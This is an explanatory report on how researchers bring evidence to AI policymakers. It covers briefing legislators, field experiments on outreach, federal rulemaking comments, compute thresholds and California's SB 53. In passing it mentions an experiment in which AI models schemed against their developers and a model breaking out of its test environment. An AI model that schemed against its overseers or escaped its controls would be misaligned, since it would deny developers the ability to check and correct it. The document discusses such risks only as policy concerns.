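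The same arithmetic supports them. Suppose an incident-reporting rule costs 0.1 and prevents no harm directly, but lets the government find out whether the risk is real, and take the precaution if it is, after six months instead of twelve. The chance that the harm strikes in the first six months is about 29 percent if the 50 percent chance builds up steadily over the year. If the risk is real, the rule therefore avoids an expected loss of about 21, so it is worth its cost once the risk is more than 0.5 percent likely to be real. That is a quarter of the probability that would justify the precaution itself. The saving disappears if companies report only what suits them, because the question then stays open for the full year. This is one reason both groups want outsiders to be able to test the companies' claims.

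## Briefing legislators and their staff

Both sides of the dispute over evidence want incident reporting and outside testing, which require a law in most countries. A legislator has to introduce that law, but first a staff member usually has to decide that the subject deserves the legislator's time.

### How a legislative office reads

*What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025) is García Martínez's account of working for ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on the most advanced AI. It reports that a British member of parliament typically has three to five staff, many of whom work mainly on constituents' problems. The same few people also prepare the member for votes on subjects such as pensions and policing. Members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures have two to four staff, and some members of the House of Lords have none. García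 Martínez judged that at least four in five of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using a chatbot for simple tasks such as help with a speech.

*SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement* (Scott, Collier and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis in which over half of American state legislators valued research evidence highly, but less than a quarter reported having access to good research. It also cites a survey in which most state policymakers said they were more likely to skim a report than read all of it. One legislator in *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators* wished that academics would get in touch more, so that ideas for bills came from evidence instead of lobbyists.

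A legislator's office also needs a way to act on what it learns. A British parliamentarian once stopped a ControlAI briefing halfway through to ask, "what can I do about it?" A single legislator can put a written question to a minister, propose an amendment, ask for a hearing or co-sponsor a colleague's bill. She cannot order a company to test its model, whereas the Brazilian mayors could act directly by having their towns send the letters.

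Suppose the researcher who tested a chatbot in English and Portuguese writes to a state legislator's office. Her email might read:

> We asked a popular chatbot 400 dangerous medical questions in English and in Portuguese. It gave harmful advice 12 times in English and 60 times in Portuguese. About 9,000 people in your district speak Portuguese at home. Your committee will question the health department about its budget on 4 March. The member could ask whether the department checks how the chatbots it recommends perform in any language other than English. I can send a draft question, and I am free to talk this week.

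The email has one finding, one local number, one date and one action. Only the finding took research, but the other three let a busy assistant use it. The local number probably helps most. *Determinants of using children's mental health research in policymaking* cites field experiments in the United States and Britain in which policymakers engaged more with evidence summaries when the data described the area they served.

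### Emails to 7,300 state legislative offices

In late 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared, the political scientists Schiff and Schiff tested what makes legislators' offices respond to a message about AI. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023), they registered their plan in advance and worked with a non-partisan AI think tank to email every state legislator in the United States, more than 7,300 offices.

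Each office received one of six emails, chosen at random. The emails paired one of three kinds of content with either an economic frame, which stressed technological competition, or an ethical frame, which stressed AI's effects on society. The narrative version told a story, such as the growing competition between the United States and China, or the arrest of Robert Williams after a facial-recognition system misidentified him. The expert-information version gave neutral facts about AI with a fact sheet. The control version only described the think tank and linked to its website. All the emails invited the legislator to a webinar on AI policy that December.

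The researchers counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked through to the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. Compared with the control email, expert information raised engagement by 28 percent and narratives by 34 percent, though Schiff and Schiff's later summary for a London School of Economics blog gives 30 percent for narratives. Narratives therefore engaged offices about as well as expert information did. This surprised the researchers, because so many people call for more technical expertise in AI policy. The economic and ethical frames also did as well as each other, among both Republicans and Democrats.

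Legislators' offices responded more in well-resourced legislatures than in states where members meet for perhaps a month a year, so a mass email mostly reaches the people who already have the most help. Offices in states with less experience of AI policy also responded more, though this difference has probably shrunk because state legislatures have passed many AI laws since then.

These percentages are relative increases, so the absolute effect depends on how many control offices engaged. The strength of the evidence that stories and facts work equally well also depends on that base rate. If 5 in 100 control offices engaged and the researchers divided the offices evenly among the three kinds of content, then 6.4 in 100 would have engaged with expert information and 6.7 in 100 with narratives. With about 2,400 offices in each group, the researchers could easily have missed a real difference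 of one percentage point in either direction.

A click also doesn't show that anyone read the page, understood it or changed their mind, and the person clicking may have been an intern. In their summary, Schiff and Schiff describe narratives as "at least as persuasive" as expert information, which overstates what clicks can show. Nobody measured whether the offices later took a position on AI or introduced a bill. The control email was a weak comparison, because it offered a page about an organisation while the others offered something about AI. The experiment is good evidence that an office will open a story about AI as readily as a fact sheet, but it doesn't show which of the two gives a legislator a more accurate picture. A legislator can't learn from one man's wrongful arrest how often such arrests happen.

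The party result may not last either. Early AI policymaking in American states appeared bipartisan. Schiff has since surveyed 129 state legislators in 44 states and followed debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois to study how partisanship takes hold of a new issue. On more established subjects, the parties already differ in how they use evidence. *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data* (Purtle, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) found that state legislators from the two parties responded differently to material they were sent on behavioural health. The Journalist's Resource reports that the two parties in Congress cite largely different studies.

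### Matching researchers with offices in Congress

A trial in the US Congress was closer to lawmaking, although it concerned child and family policy. Crowley, Scott and colleagues (2021), in *Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved*, randomly assigned 96 congressional offices either to the Research-to-Policy Collaboration programme or to a control group that received publicly available research material.

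In the programme, a trained policy associate first met the office's staff to ask about their goals and what evidence they lacked. The associate then picked researchers from a network that the programme had trained in how Congress works and the rules on lobbying. After a first meeting, offices could ask for a fact sheet, a briefing, a witness for a hearing or comments on a draft bill. No lobbying took place. Most of the congressional participants were legislative assistants and other policy staff, and only two of those surveyed were chiefs of staff.

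In an earlier pilot, ten offices made 79 requests for evidence, an average of nearly eight each, according to *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact*. This suggests that staff will use a researcher who offers help and turns up.

The trial team surveyed staff about how much they valued research, and it also read the bills that the offices introduced in the six months after the programme started.

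| Outcome | Programme offices compared with control offices |
|---|---|
| Value placed on research for understanding an issue (conceptual use) | 7% higher |
| Value placed on research for making a specific decision (instrumental use) | No clear difference |
| Value placed on research for justifying or opposing a proposal (close to symbolic use) | No clear difference |
| Offices introducing any child or family bill | No difference |
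| Offices introducing such a bill with research language | 23% more |
| Offices introducing such a bill without research language | 21% fewer |

The 23 percent refers to offices, not bills. About 65 percent of all the offices introduced at least one child or family bill with research language. Suppose the two groups were the same size. If the figure means percentage points, roughly 77 percent of programme offices introduced such a bill, against 54 percent of the others. If it means a proportional increase, the shares are about 72 and 58 percent. Either effect would be large for a few meetings.

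However, Crowley and colleagues defined "research language" broadly, counting statistics and calls for new studies as well as references to scientific findings. A bill that orders an agency to study a problem counts, and so would one that incorrectly cites a weak study. The survey result is also fragile, with a p-value of 0.04 on one of three measures. The researchers were evaluating a programme they had built themselves, which is common in this field, though random assignment and public bill texts limit how much that could bias the result.

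In *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Crowley and Scott report that federal behavioural health bills that cited scientific evidence were over three times as likely to become law as those that did not. The citations were not assigned at random, so they may not explain the difference. Bills that cited evidence may also have had more experienced sponsors and larger staffs.

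In a parallel trial of 226 researchers, those who received only standard training materials became less engaged with policymakers over the period, while those in the programme kept up their engagement, learned more about lobbying rules and came to see the contact as more valuable to their own research. These effects matter because departments seldom reward researchers for engaging with policymakers.

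Personal matching takes a lot of staff time. Scott and colleagues tested a less time-consuming version during the Covid-19 pandemic by sending 3,034 state legislators on health committees, and their staff, up to 75 short emails over about a year. Each email linked to a one- or two-page fact sheet and came in the name of the researcher who wrote it, so replies went straight to that person. Each mailing led to an average of two real exchanges, such as a request for a meeting. The legislators who received the emails wrote 24 percent more social media posts with research language about Covid-19 than the 1,016 who did not. They used more technical terms but referred 31 percent less often to producing or sharing new knowledge.

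The political scientist Adam Zelizer tested how briefings affect legislators' positions on bills. He told the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, that he worked for a caucus in a southern state legislature, met about 75 legislators and briefed each of them on four real bills drawn at random from 16. Scott and colleagues cite one result from research of this kind, in which a non-partisan technical briefing made legislators 60 percent more likely to support the bill. Nobody has run an experiment like this on an AI bill, though a state legislature with a dozen of them on its agenda would be a good place to do it.

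### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

ControlAI has the most experience briefing legislators on severe AI risk. Its staff were openly trying to win support for a policy, which makes them issue advocates in Pielke's sense. Between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, García Martínez briefed over 70 members of the British parliament and the three devolved legislatures, usually with a colleague. By early 2026 she had given more than 140 briefings.

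She asked parliamentarians to sign a public statement. It began by noting that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the heads of AI companies had called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and it asked for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. Staff and MPs who saw it early warned that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By May 2025, one in three of the lawmakers she had asked had agreed, and by February 2026 the campaign had more than 100 supporters from across the parties.

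She found that writing to parliamentarians with no known interest in AI worked better than she had expected, and that following up many times annoyed nobody. At the end of each meeting, she asked for an introduction to a colleague. She raised the claim that AI might cause human extinction by showing the list of people who had signed the 2023 statement and explaining who some of them were. If she had opened with the claim as her own, the listener would have asked why, and she lacked the standing to answer. She brought recent press articles, which parliamentarians often asked to keep, and avoided jargon. Since parliamentarians have to defend their position to others, she gave them phrases they could repeat, such as "AI is grown, not built", meaning that engineers train these systems rather than writing their behaviour line by line.

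Some objections were not about the technology. One parliamentarian assumed that a company's board would stop any dangerous product because that is a board's job. A staffer dismissed ChatGPT as good only for chicken recipes. García Martínez advises asking questions until such an assumption comes out, because more evidence about AI will not persuade someone who thinks that boards always work. A member's party affected the meetings less than whether the member had a background in computing or had worked on other coordination problems, such as the environment.

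This evidence comes from a campaign group's report on its own work, and there is no comparison group. People who accept a 45-minute meeting on AI risk are more open to the subject than those who ignore the email, so the rate of a third among the people asked should not be expected from the whole parliament. Some might have signed without a briefing, since press coverage of AI was growing over the same months. Dividing the 100 supporters by the 140 briefings would not give a success rate either, because some briefings may have been with people who had already signed, and some supporters may have heard about the campaign from colleagues. ControlAI now argues for a prohibition on superintelligence, AI that would far surpass people, and signing the earlier statement does not commit anyone to that.

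The signatures show that the early warnings were wrong. They are also a better measure than praise, which García Martínez points out parliamentarians give freely out of politeness. But signing carries little political risk for a legislator compared with proposing an amendment that their own party opposes.

ControlAI could test its method at little cost. It could list the parliamentarians it has never approached, draw half of them at random and write only to those for six months. Hansard, the official record of debates, is searchable, so anyone could count how many in each half had raised the risk in the chamber. The campaign relies on members talking to each other, so some of the effect would spill over to the other half and the comparison would understate what the briefings achieved.

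### What state committees and researchers treat as risks

A briefing has to start from what the listener already worries about. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, July 2026) compares the risks in the reports of 18 American state committees on AI with those in the AI Risk Repository, a database that sorts more than 700 risks from 65 research documents. Legislatures or governors set up the committees to advise on policy.

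| Risk | Research documents mentioning it | Committee reports mentioning it |
|---|---|---|
| False or misleading information | 37% | 44% |
| More inequality and worse jobs | 41% | 44% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 17% | 50% |
| Lack of transparency | 33% | 50% |
| Power concentrated in few hands | 41% | 16% |
| Loss of human agency | 33% | 5% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
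| AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with people's | 48% | 0% |

Of the 18 reports, 5 percent is one report and 16 percent is three. The article's text gives 13 percent for cyberattacks and weapons, which is impossible with 18 reports. The committees also discussed benefits in more depth than risks. Each report could score up to two points per topic, for a maximum of 36. The benefits of AI in government services scored 30 and the risks scored 21. No report mentioned any risk of AI in farming.

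The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat. Documents were included in the repository because they classify AI risks, so they tend to list many, while one committee report was only five pages long, an asymmetry the researchers acknowledge. They also counted any mention, however brief, and one person did most of the matching. Still, length cannot explain why the committees mentioned unequal performance three times as often as the research documents and never mentioned AI pursuing its own goals.

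A researcher can mention bias to a state committee and expect recognition, but has to explain loss of control from the beginning. This may be partly because of whom the committees heard from. New Jersey's committee heard from 35 outsiders, including 19 from industry, 11 from universities and 3 from civic groups. The work of state government is probably another reason, since states run schools, police forces and benefit offices, where biased software is a familiar problem, and have no army or intelligence service. Committees also published most of their AI reports between 2023 and 2025, before the Hugging Face incident.

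### Whether to lead with catastrophic or present harms

People who brief legislators disagree about whether to accept that starting point. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute in New York, wanted lawmakers to look at how AI affects people today. When Senator Chuck Schumer was consulting on AI legislation, she was disappointed by the emphasis on audits, which would leave poorly funded third parties to police some of the world's richest companies. She pointed to local bans on facial recognition as evidence that stricter rules can work.

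The best case for leading with present harms is that legislators can act on them more easily than on future ones. Unlike a future accident, present harms have victims who can testify at a hearing, such as Robert Williams, who was wrongly arrested after a false facial recognition match. The harms are measurable, the people who suffer them are constituents, and states already have the legal power to act. Legislators need not accept any forecast about future technology, which matters when many have seen only a mediocre chatbot. A law on present harms can also create an inspection agency and a reporting system that the state can later use for larger dangers.

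Those who lead with catastrophic harms can answer that, by the arithmetic of the evidence dilemma, a harm a hundred times larger justifies acting at a hundredth of the probability. Committee reports show that legislators already hear about bias and jobs from other people, so a briefing on loss of control adds more. The scenarios have also become easier to illustrate. In *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists, which trains scientists for policy work, points to Anthropic's April announcement of a model that the company said could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. ControlAI's signatures show that some legislators will endorse the strongest version of the claim.

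The Schiff and Schiff experiment doesn't settle this, although people may cite it as if it did. Its two frames were economic competition and ethics, the ethical stories concerned harms like wrongful arrest, and no office received an email about catastrophe.

A related worry is that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025. Headlines about AI catastrophe made readers more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. This is reassuring about public opinion but less so about legislatures, because a committee that spends its only hearing of the year on loss of control has no time left to discuss harms from hiring software.

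A briefer should probably open with the harm that the proposed measure would address. Requiring employers to test hiring software for bias would do nothing about a model that breaks out of its test environment, and a briefer who gets a meeting by talking about bias and then asks for controls on frontier models will look evasive. If a measure addresses both kinds of harm, as incident reporting does, the opening matters less, and the briefer can start with whichever harm the office already knows.

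### More advocacy or more research

People who work on AI risk also disagree about how much of this briefing they should do. In May 2025 a writer using the name Mass_Driver estimated that AI governance in the United States had three researchers for every advocate, and argued that advocates should outnumber researchers. In Mass_Driver's view, the central problem is that AI companies profit from taking risks, which publishing more papers does not change.

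García Martínez agrees that advocacy needs more people and money, though she puts less weight on the exact ratio. Her strongest evidence is that a legislator's staff of four will not go looking for technical papers, so a finding has no effect there unless someone brings it to them. Several MPs and their staff told her that technology firms often lobbied them about AI's benefits. In the United States, technology companies and investors were preparing to spend up to $200 million through two political committees on the 2026 midterm elections. She also argues that advocates do more than repeat researchers' findings, because legislators' objections have raised policy questions that took her team months to work through.

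One argument for research is that advocates depend on it. García Martínez's own briefings draw on an experiment in which AI models schemed against their developers, and on the International AI Safety Report. Another is that research earns trust, which campaigning can reduce. Scott and colleagues cite evidence that lawmakers trust university research more than work from advocacy groups and think tanks, so a well-known scientist who starts asking for signatures may lose some of the credibility that made offices listen. If advocates succeed before anyone has worked out a good measure, legislators may also pass a poor one and consider the subject closed.

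The field experiments support more contact with legislators, but they do not show that campaigning works. Crowley's programme barred lobbying, the senders in Scott's trial got help avoiding partisan language, and Schiff and Schiff's emails offered information and a webinar. None of them tested visitors who want something from the office, as ControlAI does, so they mainly support more work by people who find out what an office needs and answer its questions.

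The state committees' reports suggest that many such questions are about drafting. Several reports never defined AI, and many recommended further deliberation, more data or another committee. One of them advised the state to "enact legal protections against misuse of AI" without specifying the misuse or the protections. That committee already accepted that the state should act, but it lacked a definition, a list of the systems covered and an agency to enforce the rule. A researcher needs to know both the technology and the state's existing law to supply these.

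## Giving evidence to regulators and writing a measure into law

When a legislature acts on AI, it often leaves the definitions and thresholds to an agency or a group of experts. Researchers can then file evidence with the agency, as anyone can, or the government may ask them to help write the measure.

### Notice and comment in the United States

Congress passes broad laws, and federal agencies turn them into specific rules. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets out the usual process, called notice and comment. An agency publishes a proposed rule, accepts written comments from anyone, often for 30 to 60 days, and must consider them before it issues the final rule. Most agencies post the proposal and the comments on regulations.gov, in a numbered public file called a docket. Before proposing a rule, an agency may publish a request for information, a list of questions about a subject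 it is considering. Evidence probably has more influence at that stage, because officials who have drafted a rule have already chosen an approach.

Agencies read comments carefully because a court can strike down a rule if the agency ignored an important objection. When a company or campaign group sues, the judge looks mainly at what is in the docket. Officials therefore have to answer comments that raise a substantial point, but not hundreds of letters that only call the rule good or bad. Courts also tend to reject arguments that nobody raised while the docket was open.

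Suppose a federal health agency proposes a rule on medical chatbots, and the researcher who compared English and Portuguese decides to comment. She might write:

> Section 4(b) would require developers to test "a representative sample of patients' questions". A developer could comply by testing in English only. When we put the same dangerous medical questions to one chatbot in English and Portuguese, it gave harmful advice five times as often in Portuguese. We suggest adding "in each language in which the developer offers the product". The Portuguese test took two people three days. For products in dozens of languages, the agency could limit the duty to languages with at least 500,000 speakers in the United States. We attach our questions, the chatbot's answers and our scoring rules.

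The comment identifies a passage, explains how a company could comply and still leave patients at risk, and offers wording the agency can copy. It also admits a drawback and suggests a way to limit it, which helps officials who have to defend the rule against companies' objections. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency regulators, who valued comments containing data and technical recommendations.

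An agency can discuss a comment at length without acting on it. Tran and colleagues also cite Alexander Love's analysis of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In roughly two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, it made no accompanying change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they went on to reject, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love thinks they do this to build a record that will stand up in court, which is close to what Weiss called symbolic use. The researcher can find out whether her comment worked by comparing the proposed wording with the final wording, rather than relying on any praise in the introduction.

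### Who supplies the evidence on AI

Critics of the AI industry worry about regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules meant to restrain them. One version is information capture, in which companies submit so much technical material that officials and public-interest groups cannot keep up.

Tran and colleagues looked for signs of it in 40 federal dockets on AI from ten agencies. Each docket had led to some government response, such as guidance or a report, and together they contained 13,698 comments. The researchers dropped comments shorter than two pages and copies from mass campaigns, which left 2,664. They used language models to find every source that a comment cited and to help classify it, and checked samples of the results by hand. They then compared commenters while holding comment length constant.

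| Commenter | Citations of any kind, relative to business | Citations of research articles, relative to business |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Businesses | 1 | 1 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 |
| Civil society organisations | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| Universities | 2.4 | about 8 |

A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, mostly websites. The differences between the last four groups in total citations were not statistically significant. Trade associations cited legal sources at 3.3 times the rate of businesses. Tran and colleagues suggest a division of labour in which companies rely on informal sources while their trade associations make the legal case.

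These results are evidence against the simplest account of information capture, in which companies overwhelm an agency with studies, but they do not show that industry has little influence on AI rules. Holding length constant leaves out one way a company could flood a docket, by writing longer comments. A citation count also misses unpublished test results and cost estimates, which officials may have no other way to get. The "websites" could be anything from technical reports to company blogs. Most importantly, many of the dockets have not led to a regulation, so nobody can yet check which evidence changed the rules.

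Research on American rulemaking has found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. If that is also true of AI rules, their influence probably does not depend on citing studies. Tran and colleagues point out that companies also have large advantages in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony.

Of the 4,451 citations to research articles, 41.9 percent were to preprints, papers that researchers post online before peer review. The rate did not differ reliably between groups after the researchers accounted for comment length and repeated comments by the same organisation. By the time of the study, 401 of the 921 different preprints had appeared in a peer-reviewed venue. An official therefore cannot assume that a study in the docket has been peer reviewed, and it helps if the commenter says whether it has and attaches the data. A May 2025 executive order directs American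 agencies to rely on reproducible and transparent science, so a commenter who withholds the method makes the evidence easier to dismiss.

Over half of the 779 commenters in the self-citation analysis cited their own organisation's work at least once, and 38 of them made 55 percent of all the self-citations. Those 38 included 13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations or coalitions, so heavy self-citation is not confined to one sector. It is not necessarily improper, because a group has to cite itself if it is the only one that has run a test. But an official who reads several comments from one organisation citing the same study should count that study once.

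Tran and colleagues found that, among cited works whose authorship they could check, 15.6 percent of those cited by businesses were the businesses' own, compared with 40.3 percent for universities. This contradicts the statement in their discussion that business commenters most often refer to their own research. Preprints made up 64 percent of businesses' self-citations, compared with 39 percent of universities'. The method detects self-citation better in research articles than on websites, so it probably misses many references to company blogs.

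The researchers also apply Pielke's roles. They call civil society groups honest brokers because they cite many kinds of source, and call businesses issue advocates because they cite few. This goes beyond the data, as they partly acknowledge. They did not record which options each comment supported, and a campaign group can cite many kinds of source in support of a single policy.

### Training compute as a legal threshold

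Most comments try to change a few words in a rule, but researchers have occasionally supplied the quantity on which a whole law depends. The best example in AI is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). For a language model, a common estimate is C ≈ 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and D is the number of tokens (pieces of words) in the training run. The 6 is there because each token takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four to correct the model afterwards. A model with a trillion parameters that trains on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10^26 FLOP.

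Regulators care about what a model can do, but *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that developers often learn this only after training the model, or even after releasing it. They have to plan the training compute beforehand because they have to pay for it. Experiments between 2020 and 2022 had also shown that language models' prediction errors fall in a regular way as training compute grows, so the largest runs seemed the most likely to produce new and dangerous abilities. A compute threshold set at the level of those runs affects only the few companies that can afford them, and each of those companies does only one or two a year.

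In July 2023, Markus Anderljung and colleagues proposed rules for "frontier AI" and gave 10^26 FLOP of training compute as an example threshold. That October, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used the same figure without explaining it. The order required companies that trained a model above the threshold to tell the government about the training, the model's security and the results of safety tests. No model known at the time exceeded it, and outside estimates put GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model, at about 2 × 10^25. In December 2023, negotiators on the European Union's AI Act agreed on a threshold of 10^25, which GPT-4 exceeded by those estimates.

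| Measure | Threshold | What crossing it triggers | Who can move it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the government | Commerce Department | Revoked by President Trump in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 FLOP | A presumption of "systemic risk", with duties to notify, test, reduce risks and secure the model | European Commission | Duties apply since August 2025 |
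| California SB 1047 (2024) | 10^26 FLOP and a training cost above $100 million | Safety protocols, a shutdown capability and audits | A new state board | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 FLOP, with more duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Published safety information and incident reports | The legislature | In force since January 2026 |

The United States has not replaced the federal threshold. New York's RAISE Act, another state law on the largest models, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

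*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes training compute as "a very imperfect proxy" for risk. It argues that governments should use compute as an initial filter to choose which models to examine, and should not base high-stakes decisions on it directly. The paper praises the US executive order and the EU Act for using compute mainly in that way. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) also treats compute as an initial filter, and discusses when to update the threshold and what might replace it.

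A statute can adopt a compute threshold without the warning that compute is an imperfect measure of risk. The EU partly accounts for that warning by letting a company argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and by letting the Commission designate a model below it as posing systemic risk. California's law has no such procedures, so the developer of a dangerous model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, below the state's threshold, has no duties under the law for that model.

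In July 2025 a California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysis, *SB 53* (2025), also got the unit wrong, describing the bill as covering developers with access to 10^26 floating-point operations per second. The bill counted total operations over a whole training run. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40 percent of capacity, needs about a month to reach 10^26. No computer comes close to doing that in a second, so the law as the committee described it would have covered nobody. The bill itself did not contain the mistake, but most readers of a bill start with the summary.

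### Criticisms of compute thresholds, and the replies

The main criticism is that better training methods make a fixed compute threshold obsolete. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP in October 2023 would take 10^25 about 27 months later, in early 2026. The estimate ranged from 5 to 14 months per halving, so this tenfold drop could take from 17 to 47 months.

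A compute threshold can miss highly capable models. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model used about 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the Californian one. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which it built on V3 and which came close to OpenAI's best public model on several reasoning tests.

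Developers can also improve a model after the main training run. They can train it further on its own best answers, teach a small model to copy a large one, or let it compute for longer before each reply. Both the EU Act and SB 53 count the compute a developer uses for further training before release. Neither counts the compute used to answer users, although a model that works on a problem for hours can solve it when the same model would fail in a minute.

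Defenders of the compute threshold reply that even an inaccurate filter is useful if it is better than the alternatives when someone has to decide where to look. Efficiency gains also help the largest developers, who can combine the new methods with more chips, so the most capable models still tend to come from the largest training runs. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) compares compute with the alternatives by asking when each quantity becomes known, how well people agree on how to measure it, and whether outsiders can check it. The table is based on that discussion.

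| Quantity | When it is known | Agreement on how to measure it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of staff or revenue | At any time | High | Misses small companies with powerful models, and catches large ones that barely use AI |
| Training compute | Before training | Fairly high | Predicts risk poorly, since it ignores how people use the model |
| Results of risk evaluations | After training | Low | Nobody has settled which tests to trust |
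| Number of users | After release | Moderate | Developers of models that anyone can download may not know it |

Companies have an interest in falling outside a law's scope, so it matters whether others can check if the law applies to them. New York City requires employers who use certain automated hiring tools to publish a bias audit, but lets them judge whether their tool counts. Researchers checked 391 employers in the city and found that only 18 had posted an audit. A compute threshold is harder to evade in this way because a cloud provider can often see how much computing a customer has bought.

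Whether to raise or lower a compute threshold over time depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to catch every model with a given dangerous ability has to fall as methods improve, while one meant to cover only the few companies at the frontier has to rise as more companies can afford large training runs. Few of the laws and proposals make clear which aim they have, so an official who must update the number has little basis for choosing a new one. Bommasani and colleagues advise against using compute alone, and they want lawmakers to be able to change what is measured as well as the threshold.

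### California's expert group and SB 53

California's first attempt at such a law was Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047. It would have required developers of the largest models to write safety protocols before training, keep the ability to shut a model down, and submit to outside audits. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He agreed that the state could not wait for a disaster, but objected to a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He also warned that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might be just as dangerous.

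Newsom asked three people to prepare a report on how California should regulate AI: Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment. Their Joint California Policy Working Group published a draft in March 2025 and invited comments through an online form. It received more than 60 submissions, at least a quarter each from universities, industry and civil society. Commenters disagreed about compute thresholds, though all accepted that the thresholds had significant flaws. The final version, published in June 2025, criticised reliance on compute alone more strongly than the draft had. Unlike a federal docket, the group's summary did not attribute comments, so outsiders cannot trace which sector obtained which change.

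Wiener already had a new bill, SB 53, before the legislature. It protected whistleblowers and planned CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. In July he added duties to publish safety information and report incidents. The committee's July analysis set passages from the report beside the clauses that matched them, and the committee then amended the bill to bring it closer to the report. The text had changed again by September, when the committee's new analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), listed what was cut to meet opponents' objections. The table compares the report, the July bill with the committee's amendments, and the final law.

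| What the experts recommended | July 2025 bill | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Publish safety and security practices | Yes, for large developers | Yes, for developers above the compute line with more than $500 million in revenue |
| Disclose how much access outside testers had and how independent they were | Yes, including any limits the company placed on them | Only the extent to which outside evaluators took part |
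| Have third parties verify companies' claims | Yearly audits from 2030 | No audits |
| Protect outside researchers who test models from legal action | No | No |
| Protect whistleblowers, and consider including contractors | Employees and contractors | Only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents |
| Report incidents, with duties on developers and a voluntary route for the public | Yes | Yes, with a narrower definition of an incident |
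| Judge a model by the risk it adds to existing technology | Partly | Yes; it leaves out information that is available in similar form elsewhere |
| Avoid using training compute alone | Compute and $100 million in revenue | Compute alone brings basic duties; the fuller ones also need the revenue |
| Let officials update the thresholds and the measure | The Attorney General, by regulation | A state department advises the legislature every year |
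| Disclose where training data come from and how people use the model | No | No |

SB 53 follows the report most closely on publication and incident reporting, which place little burden on companies. The legislature cut or weakened most of the provisions that would have let outsiders check what companies publish. The maximum penalty also fell from $10 million to $1 million. But the threshold for a catastrophe fell too, from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50, which made the bill stricter.

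Senator Scott Wiener's office announced that the bill "enacts recommendations" of the working group, and the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* finds that the group's report clearly informed the drafting. Matching passages in the report and the bill support this. However, the working group did not introduce the ideas of safety protocols, audits, CalCompute or a training threshold of 10^26 operations, which were already in SB 1047. Its larger contribution was probably to make a smaller version acceptable to Governor Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047. In the announcement by the Governor of California (2025), Wiener thanked Newsom for convening the group and for working with the legislature to refine the bill.

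The experts may have made the cuts easier by acting as honest brokers. Their report takes no position on any particular bill, which probably helped people on different sides accept it but also left the experts poorly placed to object as a group when legislators dropped the audits. Independent verification was central to the group's principle of "trust but verify", yet legislators could drop it and still claim to be following the report.

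The Senate approved the final text by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed it exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) gives its effective date as 1 January 2026. KQED's headline, *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*, sums up the critical view of the law, though business groups opposed it and Anthropic supported it. In 2024 Newsom had objected to a focus on the largest and most expensive models. The new law has the same focus and narrows it further with a revenue test. That scope is easier to defend in a law that only requires companies to publish and report, but it still leaves out smaller, cheaper models.

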